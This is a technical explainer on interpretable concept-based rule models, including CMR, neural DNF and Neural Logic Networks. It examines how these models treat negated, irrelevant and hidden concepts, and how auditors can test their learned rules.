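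A few exceptions don't make a concept irrelevant either. Debot and colleagues raise p(y | c, s) to a power β, which controls how much correct answers count relative to resemblance. Suppose the selector always uses one rule for a set of bananas, and a small share q of them are soft. If we consider only the concept "soft" and these positive examples, the objective is highest when N = (1 − q(β + 2)) / (1 + qβ) and I takes the remaining probability. As long as q is below 1/(3β + 4), N is above 0.5 and "not soft" stays in the rule after rounding. That limit is one banana in seven when β = 1 and one in sixteen when β = 4. The rounded rule rejects the soft bananas, so CMR can accept them only through another rule.

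The factor doesn't apply to negative examples, because a rule that matched one completely would be true and give the wrong answer. The selected rule must be false for the model to answer "no", so at least one of its literals must contradict the example.

This leaves the rules for negative examples unconstrained. One limitation Debot and colleagues list is that CMR gives only positive explanations. When it predicts that a fruit isn't a banana, it shows only a rule that turned out false.

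### What the learned rulebooks contain

The extra factor doesn't remove the empty and impossible rules. In CEBaB, a dataset of restaurant reviews, the concepts record whether the food, ambience, service and noise level are good, bad or unknown. The printed rulebook for "negative review" has seven rules. One is empty, three require the food to be good, bad and unknown at once, and only the other three could describe a real review. The selector can still produce a "yes" by choosing the empty rule and a "no" by choosing an impossible one.

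Even the plausible rules overlap. One rule for "positive review" requires bad food, service that isn't good and no information about noise. One rule for "negative review" has the same requirements and also requires that the ambience isn't good. Every review that satisfies the negative rule therefore satisfies the positive one, and the selector has to pick between them.

For the celebrity photographs, Debot and colleagues formally verified that the model with twelve concepts never predicts wavy hair for a bald person. Two of the three rules for "wavy hair" contain "not bald". The third requires all twelve concepts to be present, including "bald" and "blond hair", and the paper treats it as always false because nobody has both. But CMR predicts each concept separately, so the formula doesn't prevent it from predicting both. The proof needs the extra assumption "never both bald and blond", which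 the software would have to enforce.

Under that assumption, the rulebook also guarantees that the model never classifies a bald person as male, because both usable rules for "male" contain "not bald". The paper doesn't mention this guarantee, which is plainly undesirable. An engineer who checks only for the properties they hope to find would miss it, so it is worth listing the concepts that every usable rule for a class negates.

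The printed rules are also easy to misread, because their notation changes between datasets. A concept missing from a printed rule is irrelevant for reviews and faces but negated for digits and birds, where irrelevant concepts appear in parentheses. A blank rule therefore means "always true" for reviews but "every concept is absent" for digits. The printed rule for the sooty albatross shows 19 positive literals and omits 93 negated ones.

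### Accuracy, recovered rules and interventions

Debot and colleagues compared CMR with other models on six tasks. For the three celebrity attributes, a prediction counts as correct only if all three are right. For the birds, they used ten species and measured the area under the ROC curve, where 50 is chance. All the other figures are percentages of correct predictions:

| Task | CMR | Deep Concept Reasoner | Concept embedding model | Bottleneck with a small network | Network without concepts |
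|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 97.3 | 90.7 | 92.4 | 97.4 | 83.3 |
| The same, without concepts for 0 and 1 | 94.7 | 92.2 | 92.9 | 72.5 | 83.3 |
| Odd or even coloured digits | 99.1 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| Celebrity attributes | 63.2 | 35.7 | 65.4 | 50.3 | 65.3 |
| Birds | 60.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 | 55.8 | 64.1 |
| Restaurant reviews | 85.1 | 67.3 | 83.3 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

CMR is close to the best concept-based model on every task. The selector's contribution is clearest in the second row, where there are no concepts for 0 and 1. The bottleneck loses 25 points there, and CMR loses fewer than 3. The rulebooks for the sums 3 and 4 both contain a rule in which the only recognised digit is a 3. The other digit must be a 0 for the sum 3 and a 1 for the sum 4, but no concept distinguishes them. The selector has to supply that information from the embedding of the images it receives.

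On the two tasks with known rules, CMR recovered every rule in each of three runs. For the sums, it learned one rule for each pair of digits. For the coloured digits, it learned that red and green are irrelevant to whether a digit is odd or even. Each digit appeared in both colours, so this is good evidence that the training method can separate irrelevant concepts from negated ones if the data vary enough. The selector for the sums also received only the concept predictions, so it couldn't use other information in the images. However, Debot and colleagues chose the size of the rulebook and the value of β partly by looking at the learned rules, which is harder when the correct rules are unknown.

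The experimenters also tested what happens when an expert adds rules during training. They limited the rulebook for each sum to nine rules, and CMR merged some pairs of digits into single rules. One rule for the sum 3 made four concepts irrelevant (1 and 3 for the first digit, 2 and 0 for the second) and negated the rest. This rule covers 1 + 2 and 3 + 0, but would also accept 1 + 0 and 3 + 2. The experimenters then added all the missing rules except one and continued training for 100 epochs. CMR began to use the added rule for 1 + 2, and the merged rule turned into the correct one for 3 + 0. Merged rules became correct in this way in every run.

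Debot and colleagues also corrected the concepts by replacing the predicted digits with the true ones, which raised accuracy on the sums to 100% for CMR and 94.1% for the Deep Concept Reasoner.

In another experiment on the restaurant reviews, CMR used only the rules from a decision tree and was more accurate than the tree. Because the rules were the same, Debot and colleagues attribute the improvement to the selector. For an auditor, this means that part of CMR's accuracy comes from a step that the rule doesn't explain.

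In their 2025 study, Debot and Marra removed the selector's influence by applying all of CMR's rules at once and answering "yes" if any of them was true. Enough rules of this kind can express digit addition perfectly, but the rules that CMR learned did not. CMR was either accurate or independent of its selector, but not both. When they supplied rules from a decision tree and let CMR learn three more, it came close to perfect on both measures. They had switched off the resemblance factor in these tests, so the failure may not occur in CMR as designed. The improvement still suggests that the weakness lay in how CMR learned its rules, since the same kind of rule worked well when it came from a tree.

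### Rules for the concepts themselves

CMR explains the step from concepts to class, but an ordinary neural network still predicts the concepts. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* introduces H-CMR, which also uses stored rules to predict concepts. A neural network predicts a few source concepts directly from the input. Each remaining concept has its own small rulebook, whose rules use other concepts in the same three roles, and a selector picks one rule from it for each input.

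Circular definitions would make the rules impossible to evaluate. H-CMR therefore learns a number for each concept, and a rule may use only concepts with higher numbers than the concept it defines. The model makes all other concepts irrelevant in that rule.

When a person corrects a source concept, the correction can spread to a dependent concept by changing which rule H-CMR selects for it and the result of that rule. H-CMR predicted concepts about as accurately as the models compared with it, and improved far more from corrections than a network that predicts each concept separately. Experts can also specify a role by setting its probability to 1. On digit addition, supplying rules that define 18 concepts in terms of 10 others kept accuracy high when many training labels were missing.

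Some learned rules show that a stored negation may mean little when read alone. One rule for birds is "black throat if not yellow throat", which would wrongly predict a black throat for every white-throated bird. Another rule infers hooves from a long neck, which works for horses but not for swans. In H-CMR, a rule has to be right only when the selector picks it.

H-CMR can represent any classification with just two rules per concept. For "black throat", these could be "brown forehead" and "no brown forehead". Exactly one of them is true for any bird, so the selector can get either answer by choosing between them. CMR could learn the same pair. Neither rule is empty or impossible, so an auditor who only looked for such rules would miss the problem. The resemblance factor doesn't prevent this, because each positive example can use the rule that matches it and each negative example can use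 the rule that doesn't match it.

H-CMR's printed formula for evaluating a rule leaves out the term for irrelevant concepts, so in an implementation that followed it literally, a single irrelevant concept would make any rule false. A larger β gives more weight to resemblance in H-CMR, but more weight to correct answers in CMR.

The selector also works with a fixed set of linear formulas or other equations in place of logic rules, as in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026), which reports gains of up to 65% over Boolean rules on tasks with many concepts. A linear formula doesn't store each concept's role (P, N or I), so a reader has to infer it from the sign and size of the concept's weight.

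## Reading roles from the signs of weights: neural DNF models

In a linear formula, the sign of a weight shows whether a concept counts for or against the class, but no single concept is required. Neural DNF models constrain the formula so that it behaves like a logic rule. A positive weight then stands for a positive literal, a negative weight for a negated one and a zero weight for an irrelevant concept. Like the Concept-based Memory Reasoner, these models store the roles, but they use one number per concept in each rule instead of three probabilities.

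### A neuron that acts as "and" or "or"

Cingillioglu and Russo (2021), in *pix2rule*, introduced the building block, which they call a semi-symbolic layer. Its inputs run from −1 (false) to +1 (true), with 0 for unknown, so multiplying an input by −1 negates it. Each neuron, or node, computes:

y = tanh( Σᵢ wᵢ·xᵢ + β ), where β = δ · ( max |wᵢ| − Σᵢ |wᵢ| )

Tanh maps the result to a value between −1 and 1, and a value above 0 counts as true. The weights determine the bias β, which an ordinary neuron learns separately. The node acts as "and" if δ = 1 and as "or" if δ = −1.

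Suppose the weights are 6 for "yellow", −6 for "round" and 0 for "soft". The absolute weights add up to 12 and the largest is 6, so the bias is −6 for "and" and 6 for "or". These are the values before tanh:

| Yellow | Round | Weighted sum | "And" node | "Or" node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 12 | 6, true | 18, true |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −6, false | 6, true |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −6, false | 6, true |
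| −1 | 1 | −12 | −18, false | −6, false |

The "and" node computes yellow ∧ ¬round, and "soft" has no effect on it. A layer of "and" nodes followed by a layer of "or" nodes gives each class a rule in disjunctive normal form, hence the name neural DNF.

The appendix to *pix2rule* contains a small error in the derivation of the bias. When one literal becomes false, Cingillioglu and Russo subtract its weight once, but the sum changes by twice the weight because the input moves from +1 to −1. Their subtraction gives |w|/2 − Σ|w|, and they then replace the first term with the largest weight to get the published formula, max|w| − Σ|w|. Subtracting the weight twice gives this formula directly when the weights are equal.

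Training starts with δ close to 0, so the nodes at first behave almost like ordinary neurons, and the magnitude of δ is then gradually increased to 1. This avoids a problem with fuzzy versions of "and", in which one false input among many determines the result and the other inputs get almost no gradient.

The signs of the weights in a neural DNF model are more informative than the copied signs in a logic explained network. Raising a concept with a negative weight never raises the node's output, whatever the values of the other concepts. The concept's literal can also be false for a given example, in which case it counts against the rule.

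### From weights to a logic program

Trained weights are rarely as tidy as 6, −6 and 0. Cingillioglu and Russo get a rule out of them in four steps:

1. Set each weight to 0 in turn, and leave it there if the model's performance hardly drops.
2. Choose a threshold τ by trying a range of values. Set weights of size τ or less to 0 and the rest to +6 or −6, depending on their sign. Since tanh(6) is almost 1, the outputs are then close to fully true or false.
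3. Repeat the first step.
4. Translate each node into a rule.

For example, an "and" node with weights (6, 0, 0, −6) becomes the rule c ← a₁, not a₄. The result is an answer set program, a kind of logic program, so its "not" is default negation, which also holds when nobody recorded the concept.

In *Neural DNF-MT*, Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025) prove that a network whose weights are all −6, 0 or +6 always gives the same truth values as its program. The translation works in both directions, so an engineer can edit the rules and load them back into the network. They trained an agent to walk through three doors to a goal, then changed the task so that the agent had to operate the goal like a door instead of stepping onto it. An ordinary network trained on the first task failed the second. The researchers edited a few of the neural DNF network's rules and converted them back, and it completed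 the new task in the minimum number of steps without retraining.

The proof starts from a network with thresholded weights, so it doesn't guarantee that this network behaves like the trained one. In one run, the "or" node for an action had weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33 on its inputs from three "and" nodes. The "and" node with weight 0.76 couldn't trigger the action alone. Thresholding raised all three weights to 6, which let that node trigger the action alone, and the program selected two actions at once. The other 25 runs that had learned the task produced working programs.

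An "or" node can also have a negative weight on an "and" node, which produces rules such as d ← not c. If c stands for yellow ∧ ¬round, class d holds when the fruit is not yellow or is round, so the negative weight reverses the signs of both concepts. An auditor therefore has to combine the signs of both weights on the path to tell whether a concept counts for or against a class.

Cingillioglu and Russo tested the extraction on logical data and on images. The logical task was to detect hidden patterns in a graph. At the hardest level, the true rules averaged about 51 literals. The extracted rules were 99% accurate, while FastLAS, a purely symbolic rule learner, had not finished the medium level after 16 hours.

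On images, the network had to learn its own concepts, and thresholding often greatly reduced its accuracy. With 1,000 training images, median accuracy on a task about an object lying between two identical ones fell only from 100% to 97%. On a harder task with 5,000 images, it fell from 96% to 51%, which is no better than guessing.

Even a successfully extracted rule can be unreadable. One rule for the "between" task was 97% accurate but had eight literals, four of them negated, about relations the network had invented. Cingillioglu and Russo examined the relation whose removal reduced accuracy most and found no pattern in the shapes, colours or positions of the objects it applied to. Nobody can say which property is absent when such a rule uses "not", even though the "not" has an exact logical meaning.

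### One node, several rules

*Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (Baugh, Perreault and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the loss from thresholding to nodes that no single rule can describe. One example is an "and" node over five concepts with weights (−6, −2, −2, 2, −6). The absolute weights add up to 18, so the bias is 6 − 18 = −12.

If every input is −1 or +1, there is a simple way to predict the node's answer. Its value before tanh is the largest weight minus twice the total weight of the false literals. The node is therefore true exactly when its false literals weigh less than half the largest weight in total, which here means less than 3. The literals ¬a₁ and ¬a₅ weigh 6 each, so both must be true. The other three weigh 2 each, so the node tolerates one false literal among them but not two:

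| False literals | Value before tanh | Trained node | Rule with all five literals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | true | true |
| One of ¬a₂, ¬a₃, a₄ | 2 | true | **false** |
| Two of ¬a₂, ¬a₃, a₄ | −2 | false | false |
| ¬a₁ or ¬a₅ (or both) | −6 or lower | false | false |

The last column shows the result of thresholding at τ = 0, which turns all five weights into +6 or −6 and gives one rule:

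c ← not a₁, not a₂, not a₃, a₄, not a₅

The trained node accepts four combinations of concept values, and this rule accepts only one of them. A threshold of 2 removes the three weak concepts and leaves c ← not a₁, not a₅. That rule accepts all four combinations, but also four that the node rejects. No threshold gives the right answer, whereas three rules together reproduce the node exactly:

- c ← not a₁, not a₃, a₄, not a₅ (omits a₂)
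- c ← not a₁, not a₂, a₄, not a₅ (omits a₃)
- c ← not a₁, not a₂, not a₃, not a₅ (omits a₄)

The concept a₂ is negated in two of these rules and irrelevant in the other, so a single role for the whole node can't express all three. Treating a₂ as negated throughout would require its absence in every case, while treating it as irrelevant would lose the cases in which it matters. Baugh and colleagues call such a node entangled. Reading the roles directly from the signs of its weights leads to the same mistake as thresholding.

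The rules from one node can differ in which concepts are relevant, but not in whether a concept is negated, because each concept's weight has only one sign. The network therefore needs two "and" nodes for XOR, where each concept is negated in one rule but not in the other.

A concept can also be irrelevant when its weight is nonzero but too small, compared with the others, to change the node's yes-or-no answer. If the three weak weights in the example each had a size of 0.9, all three literals could be false and the sizes of their weights would still add up to less than the limit of 3, so none of those concepts could change the answer.

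The disentanglement method applies this reasoning by keeping concepts with at least half the largest weight in every rule. It then searches for sets of weaker concepts whose combined weight is less than half the largest weight but would reach that limit if any other concept were added. Each set gives one rule, which omits the concepts in the set. If the node has a negative weight to the class, the method instead writes rules for the inputs that make the node false and connects them positively to the class, which removes the reversed signs described above.

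### The cost of translation

Baugh and colleagues compared the F1 scores of trained networks with those of the rules extracted by each method. The table shows how much F1 fell, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | Loss with thresholding | Loss with disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| Monk (artificial logic problem) | 0.076 | 0.008 |
| Breast cancer | 0.050 | 0.003 |
| Mushrooms | 0.316 | 0.029 |
| Diabetes | 0.031 | 0.021 |
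| Car evaluation | 0.122 | 0.027 |
| Forest cover | 0.036 | 0.043 |
| Genes in flower development | 0.085 | 0.007 |
| Genes in budding yeast | 0.159 | 0.007 |
| Genes in fission yeast | 0.141 | 0.013 |
| Genes in the mammalian cell cycle | 0.045 | 0.005 |

Disentanglement lost less than thresholding on nine of the ten datasets. The figures for breast cancer and forest cover are uncertain, because they don't match the scores elsewhere in the paper. Those scores imply that disentanglement gained 0.047 on breast cancer and lost 0.036 on forest cover, the same as thresholding did there.

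Part of the remaining loss comes from the "or" layer, where the method still uses thresholding. Disentanglement needs inputs of exactly −1 or +1, but the outputs of "and" nodes often lie in between. In one example, two "and" nodes gave −0.52 and 0.54, and the class node above them was true. Rounding these outputs to −1 and +1 made the class node false, although the truth value of each "and" node stayed the same. The class node depended on the strength of the hidden outputs, which a rule over true and false values leaves out.

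The search can also become slow because its running time grows exponentially with the number of concepts a node uses, so pruning the network first helps.

The extracted rules are short. For diabetes, there were about 28 rules with two literals each on average, while a decision tree had more than 31,000 branches. The F1 scores were 0.861 for the rules and 0.871 for the tree. The negations are also easy to interpret. For numerical features such as blood glucose, the network learns cut-offs and uses concepts of the form "feature > cut-off", so a negated literal means the measurement is at or below the cut-off.

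These are all tabular datasets, so the results don't show how much accuracy a model would lose if it had to predict its concepts from photographs. The forest cover dataset comes closest to that case, because a neural network computes its concepts from the raw features. Disentanglement also lost the most accuracy on this dataset. Baugh and colleagues note that their guarantee for "and" nodes doesn't cover concepts the network learns.

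### Weights as probabilities: Neural Logic Networks

In a neural DNF model, a weight of 2 has no meaning until someone compares it with the other weights. Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, use weights between −1 and 1 that can be read individually. A weight of 0.8 in an "and" node means that the concept is necessary with a probability of 80%, and −0.8 means the same for its absence. The concept values c run from 0 to 1, and each concept contributes one factor:

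- If the weight A is positive or zero, the factor is 1 − A·(1 − c).
- If the weight A is negative, the factor is 1 − |A|·c.

The node's output is the product of these factors and a bias a. Suppose the weights are 0.8 for "yellow" and −0.6 for "round", and a is 0.9. A yellow fruit that isn't round scores 1 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, and a yellow, round fruit scores 1 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

Apart from the bias, this is the Concept-based Memory Reasoner's formula with either P or N fixed at 0. A weight of 0.8 corresponds to P = 0.8, N = 0 and I = 0.2. A single weight can represent all three values because P and N are never both nonzero. For a literal to change sign during training, its weight has to pass through 0, where the concept is irrelevant.

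The biases account for factors that nobody observed. In an "and" node, a is the probability that any unobserved requirements hold when the observed ones do. If one in ten of the fruits that satisfy the banana rule is a yellow courgette, a is 0.9. The "or" node for a class combines its rules as follows, where Oⱼ is the probability that rule j is sufficient for the class and rⱼ is the rule's value:

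class score = 1 − (1 − o) · ∏ⱼ (1 − Oⱼ·rⱼ)

Here o is the probability that the class holds even when no rule applies, as with an unripe green banana. The weights Oⱼ can't be negative, so a concept has the same sign for the class as it has in the rule.

After training, Perreault and colleagues round the weights to −1, 0 or 1, one at a time, starting with the output layer and, within each layer, with the largest weights. For each weight, they compare the model's error with the weight at 0 and at full strength, and keep the better value. This is slower than applying one threshold, but it accounts for each weight's effect. They then set a to the share of a rule's matches that belong to the class, and estimate o in a similar way from the examples the rules don't explain.

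These biases describe the training data. One of the rules for a kidney dataset is "diabetes, therefore chronic kidney disease". Together with three other rules, it classifies all 400 patients correctly, so every patient recorded as diabetic in the data has kidney disease. That isn't true of diabetics in general. Perreault and colleagues warn against treating rules from such a small dataset as exact.

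Each rule gives a missing value its own weight, which estimates the probability that the real value would have satisfied the rule's condition. This weight isn't rounded, so a missing value doesn't have to count as either presence or absence.

The main comparison is with the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), which adds up the results of its rules in a linear output layer. The table shows F1 scores in percent and the average number of rules for five of the eight tests:

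| Dataset | Neural Logic Network | Rules | RRL | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100 | 8 | 100 | 314 |
| Chess endgame | 99.3 | 9 | 99.5 | 462 |
| Monk's second problem | 79.2 | 19 | 95.3 | 101 |
| Kidney disease | 98.1 | 7 | 98.9 | 35 |
| Adult (census data) | 65.4 | 69 | 80.3 | 2,855 |

The Neural Logic Network needs far fewer rules but scores much lower on some tasks. On tic-tac-toe, where the task is to tell from the final board whether × has won, it found exactly the eight winning lines. It recovered about half of the 15 true rules for Monk's second problem. In a separate test on Boolean networks (systems of on/off variables that update by logic rules), it found all the correct rules for four datasets using 40% of the data.

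Different training runs can give different rules, even when every run reaches perfect accuracy. In a preliminary test on tic-tac-toe, the network learned the three rows and three columns, but replaced the two diagonals with rules under which × wins if a diagonal has no ○ on it. The full set of rules classifies every finished game in the data correctly, but it would also classify an empty board as a win for ×, because no square contains an ○.

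### Truth values from a language model

The concepts in a neural DNF model can come from a language model as well as from an image network or a table. *TELLER* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) detects fake news by asking a language model eight kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a message contains adequate background information. If p is the language model's probability of answering "yes" rather than "no", the truth value is 2p − 1, so an even split gives 0, for unknown. *TELLER* also fills unused inputs with 0 when a story has fewer statements than the network has room for, so a zero can mean that the language model gave "yes" and "no" equal probability or that there was no statement to judge.

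A modified neural DNF layer then learns rules over the answers. With the language model Llama 2 (13B), the system classified 74.5% of celebrity news stories correctly, compared with 52.6% when Llama 2 classified the stories directly.

The signs in the rules extracted for these stories can be hard to follow. The class "real" holds if either of two conjunctions is false, and one of the conjunctions is the other with an extra literal. After simplification, any one of four conditions is enough to make a story "real", and one of them is that the story does *not* contain adequate background information. A story can also satisfy the rule for "fake", in which case the model predicts the class with the higher score.

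Liu and colleagues noticed the implausible sign and removed the concept by setting its weight to zero, which hardly changed the accuracy. They then found that the language model had mostly answered "no" to this question for real stories. So the sign matched the answers in the data, but those answers did not reliably show whether a story contained adequate background information.

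## Checking what a negated or omitted concept means in a learned rule

A concept's role in a rule (positive, negated or irrelevant) determines how a value of zero affects the rule. A zero makes a positive literal false, so the rule can't fire. It makes a negated literal true, and it has no effect if the concept is irrelevant. But the role doesn't show whether the concept was absent or couldn't be seen, because both can reach the rule as a zero.

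### Hiding one concept

One way to test how a model handles a concept that isn't visible in the image is to give it a photograph of a yellow fruit with a leaf hiding its outline. If the model uses the banana rule, yellow ∧ ¬round, the result depends on the number the encoder outputs for "round".

If the encoder outputs 0, every model that uses values from 0 to 1 treats the fruit as not round. A neural DNF model codes absence as −1, so it makes the same mistake if its encoder outputs −1. The models differ when the encoder outputs a value halfway between absent and present, which is 0.5 on the first scale and 0 on the second:

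| Model | "Round" coded as absent | "Round" coded halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Logic explained network | writes "not round" | writes "round" |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | "not round" is 1 | the literal is 0.5 with either sign |
| Concept-based Memory Reasoner | "not round" is 1 | 0.5, which rounding turns into 0 or 1 |
| Neural DNF model | the node's value is 6 (true) | the node's value is 0 (counts as false) |

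The logic explained network's extraction step treats a concept as positive if its value is 0.5 or above. If "round" has a value of 0.5 and the network still classifies the fruit as a banana, the explanation is "yellow and round, therefore banana", even though nobody observed a round fruit. At 0.49, "round" would have appeared negated.

In the Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR), the literal is the smaller of max(1 − s, c) and max(1 − c, s), where s is the sign and c the truth degree. When c = 0.5, the literal is 0.5 whatever s is, because neither term can be below 0.5 and at least one equals it. If "round" is fully relevant, the fruit's score is then 0.5, which is exactly the threshold. That score is sensible for a fruit with an unseen outline, but the printed rule still contains "round" or "not round" and looks as definite as any other.

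The Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR) would also give 0.5 for either sign if it used the probabilities directly. But in the experiments, Debot and colleagues convert the concept values to 0 or 1 at a 50% threshold, without specifying what happens at exactly 50%. One of their proofs groups "at least 50%" with the concepts that are present. Under that convention, the hidden outline counts as round and the banana rule rejects the fruit. If the code used "greater than" instead of "at least", the outline would count as not round and the rule would accept the fruit as a banana.

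The neural DNF node with weights of 6 for "yellow" and −6 for "round" and a bias of −6 initially gives a different value in each of the three cases. For a yellow fruit, its value before tanh is 6 if "round" is absent, −6 if it is present, and 0 if the outline is unseen, because an unseen outline adds nothing to the weighted sum (6 + 0 − 6 = 0).

But Baugh and colleagues count any output of 0 or less as false, so the final answer is the same for an unseen outline as for a round one. Each unseen concept also lowers the node's value by the size of its weight, and a false literal lowers it by twice that. In a rule with equal weights, two unseen concepts therefore count against the class as much as one false literal.

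The logic program extracted from this node gives the opposite answer and accepts the banana, because its "not" is default negation, which holds whenever a concept is not known to be true. The proof that the network and the program agree covers only inputs of exactly −1 or +1, so an auditor should run the hidden-concept test on both.

The number the encoder outputs for a hidden concept depends largely on its training labels. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a system where an object detector labels the training images but checks only for concepts listed for the image's class. The original version labeled every other concept 0. A human audit of 453 image–concept pairs added evidence that these concepts can't be assumed absent, and the paper recommends leaving them out of the training loss.

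Leaving out the false zeros for unlisted concepts changed what the model learned. Removing the unlisted concepts from the model trained with those zeros raised its accuracy from 81.9% to 86.5%. In the model trained without them, the same removal lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 80.9% and changed 31% of the predictions. The comparison is hard to interpret because the lists depend on the class, so removing everything outside a list may itself reveal the class. Leaving out the false zeros also doesn't train the encoder to output 0.5 when a leaf blocks the view.

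### Treating an unseen concept as irrelevant

One could reply that the models can already handle hidden concepts by making them irrelevant. DCR's relevance network could drop "round" when a leaf covers the outline, and CMR's selector, which usually reads the input, could pick a rule that doesn't use "round".

Their training does not require this, however, and CMR's training can even work against it. Suppose half of the bananas that use a rule are visibly not round, and the other half have hidden outlines but the annotators still labelled "round" as 0. The term that makes rules resemble their examples then favours giving "round" the negated role for all of these bananas.

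Even if a model learned to drop unseen concepts, "irrelevant" would become harder to interpret. The term already has more than one meaning in CMR. Debot and colleagues point out that increasing β, which gives more weight to correct answers, makes it easier for CMR to treat a concept as irrelevant if the encoder predicts it poorly. A rule without "round" could then mean that shape doesn't matter, that the encoder recognises shapes poorly, or that a leaf hid the object.

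The model still judges the fruit if it drops the concept. An irrelevant literal has the value 1, the same value "not round" gets when the fruit isn't round, so the model accepts the fruit whether it keeps or drops the literal, although dropping it removes a false observation from the explanation. Dropping a positive literal can be worse than keeping it. If poor lighting hides the colour and "yellow" gets a 0, the banana rule rejects the fruit, but if the model drops "yellow", the rule accepts any fruit that isn't round.

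Still, dropping a missing concept can work better than filling in a zero. Barbiero and colleagues trained several models on the three most frequent concepts in a set of celebrity photographs, then tested them on the third, fourth and fifth most frequent. DCR can process whatever concepts it receives, but the other models need a fixed number of inputs, so Barbiero and colleagues filled the gaps with zeros. Those models presumably treated the zeros as meaning that two of the three concepts they had learned from were absent in every test photograph, and the interpretable ones performed almost at random. Part of DCR's lead on this dataset may therefore come from how the experiment handled missing concepts.

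A safer method is to evaluate the rule with both possible values of the hidden concept. For the yellow fruit, the answer is yes if "round" is 0 and no if it is 1, so the model should pass the case to a person. For a green fruit, the answer is no whatever the hidden outline is. A single "and" rule can be checked without trying every combination, because the answer is no if any visible literal is false. If all the visible literals are true and a relevant concept is hidden, the answer is undetermined.

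This only works if the model has a separate signal that a concept is hidden or uncertain. *ReCBM* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026) revises concepts using relations between them, such as one implying or excluding another, and uses uncertainty to control how much each concept contributes. In the paper's experiments, this improved the recovery of both concepts and classes when some concepts were missing or flipped. Values the model infers this way are still not observations, so an audit log should mark them as inferred.

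Another option is to make "unknown" a separate concept, as in the restaurant reviews that Debot and colleagues used. Several rules for these reviews contain "noise unknown", so a reader can see that the review didn't mention noise. But this helps only if the rule includes the concept. One rule for "positive review" requires that the food is not bad but leaves out "food unknown", so a review that never discusses the food satisfies this condition as well as one that praises it.

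### Copied signs in the Deep Concept Reasoner

A logic explained network copies each sign from the concept's value by design. DCR predicts each sign with a neural network, whose output could in principle be independent of the concept's value. But the network can also learn to copy the value, because its input is the concept's embedding, which mixes a "present" and an "absent" vector and so encodes whether the concept is present. If the network learns to output 1 for embeddings that look "present" and 0 for those that look "absent", every literal is true.

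The rules that Barbiero and colleagues use to explain DCR's mistakes fit this pattern:

| Dataset | Concept values | Rule | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0, 0 | ¬c₀ ∧ ¬c₁, therefore class 0 | 1 |
| Trigonometry (three cases) | 0, 1, 1 | ¬c₀ ∧ c₁ ∧ c₂, therefore class 1 | 0 |
| Trigonometry | 0, 1, 0 | ¬c₀ ∧ c₁ ∧ ¬c₂, therefore class 0 | 1 |

All 14 literals in the five rules repeat the example's own concept values. This is almost inevitable with τ = 100, because a rule must then list all the concept values of an example it accepts. The rule given for a wrong prediction is therefore just as true of the example as the rule given for a correct one.

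The Trigonometry rules are also misleading. The concept c₂ is irrelevant to the class, but the rules differ only in its sign, so a reader would conclude that c₂ decides the class. In other examples from the same paper, DCR predicts class 1 when c₀ and c₁ are both true, once with c₂ true and once with c₂ false.

The table doesn't establish Barbiero and colleagues' conclusion that DCR made the Trigonometry mistakes because it had predicted some concepts wrongly. In all four cases, c₀ and c₁ have different values, which fit either class, so DCR could have made the same mistakes even if it had predicted every concept correctly.

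The DCR paper suggests that DCR found a mislabelled example in the XOR dataset, but a wrong label is unlikely because a formula computes the labels from the coordinates. A correctly labelled example would also look mislabelled if one coordinate was just above 0.5 and the encoder treated it as below.

The rules for the classes that DCR rejects would be more informative. If a rule rejects an example, at least one of its relevant literals is false, which means the sign network gave that concept a sign that differs from its value. The paper doesn't print these rules for the five mistakes, but anyone with access to the model can compute them.

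### Flipping a concept and regenerating the rule

A copied sign isn't always wrong, as the XOR rules show. To find out whether a sign matters, an auditor has to change the concept and see what happens to both the rule and the answer:

1. Record the rule and the prediction for a yellow fruit that isn't round.
2. Change the truth degree of "round" from 0 to 1, but keep its embedding. DCR's networks still produce the same rule, and "not round" is now false.
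3. Change the embedding as well, by replacing the mixture with the "present" vector. Let the networks write a new rule and evaluate it.
4. Compare the two answers.

With the old rule, the answer is always no if "not round" was fully relevant. That follows from the meaning of "and" and provides no evidence about the sign. The regenerated rule is the real test:

| Regenerated rule | Answer | What it suggests |
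|---|---|---|
| yellow ∧ ¬round | no | "not round" was a real condition |
| yellow ∧ round | yes | the sign was copied |
| yellow | yes | the class didn't need "not round" |
| yellow ∧ soft, for a firm fruit | no | "round" affects the answer by changing the rest of the rule |

The "present" vector for a fruit that isn't round is artificial and may still contain other information about that fruit. Photographs of yellow, round fruits, such as lemons, are a useful second test, although these fruits also differ from bananas in other ways.

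Barbiero and colleagues ran a related experiment to find counterfactuals, small changes that lead to a different prediction. They ranked the concepts by relevance and flipped them one at a time until the prediction changed. They don't specify whether DCR generated a new rule after each flip. For XOR, one flip was enough. In both Trigonometry examples they list, the first flip made the original rule false, since the rule contains all three concepts, but the prediction changed only after the second flip.

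They also measured how quickly the model's confidence fell as they flipped more concepts. The table below shows the area under the confidence curve, where a lower value means a faster fall:

| Model | XOR | Trigonometry | Dot | Mutagenicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCR | 0.344 | 0.255 | 0.394 | 0.705 |
| Decision tree | 0.339 | 0.395 | 0.443 | 0.185 |

In Barbiero and colleagues' figures, DCR had the lowest value on two of the four datasets, not three as they write, since the decision tree was slightly lower on XOR. On Mutagenicity, DCR's confidence stayed high for much longer than the tree's. They attribute this to DCR's rules giving equal relevance to many concepts. Equal relevance can't be the whole explanation if the rule stayed fixed, because one false literal with high relevance brings the whole rule close to 0. If DCR generated a new rule with new signs after each flip, its confidence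 could stay high, as one would expect from copied signs. The results also varied widely between runs, so this is only a reason to repeat the test and record the rules.

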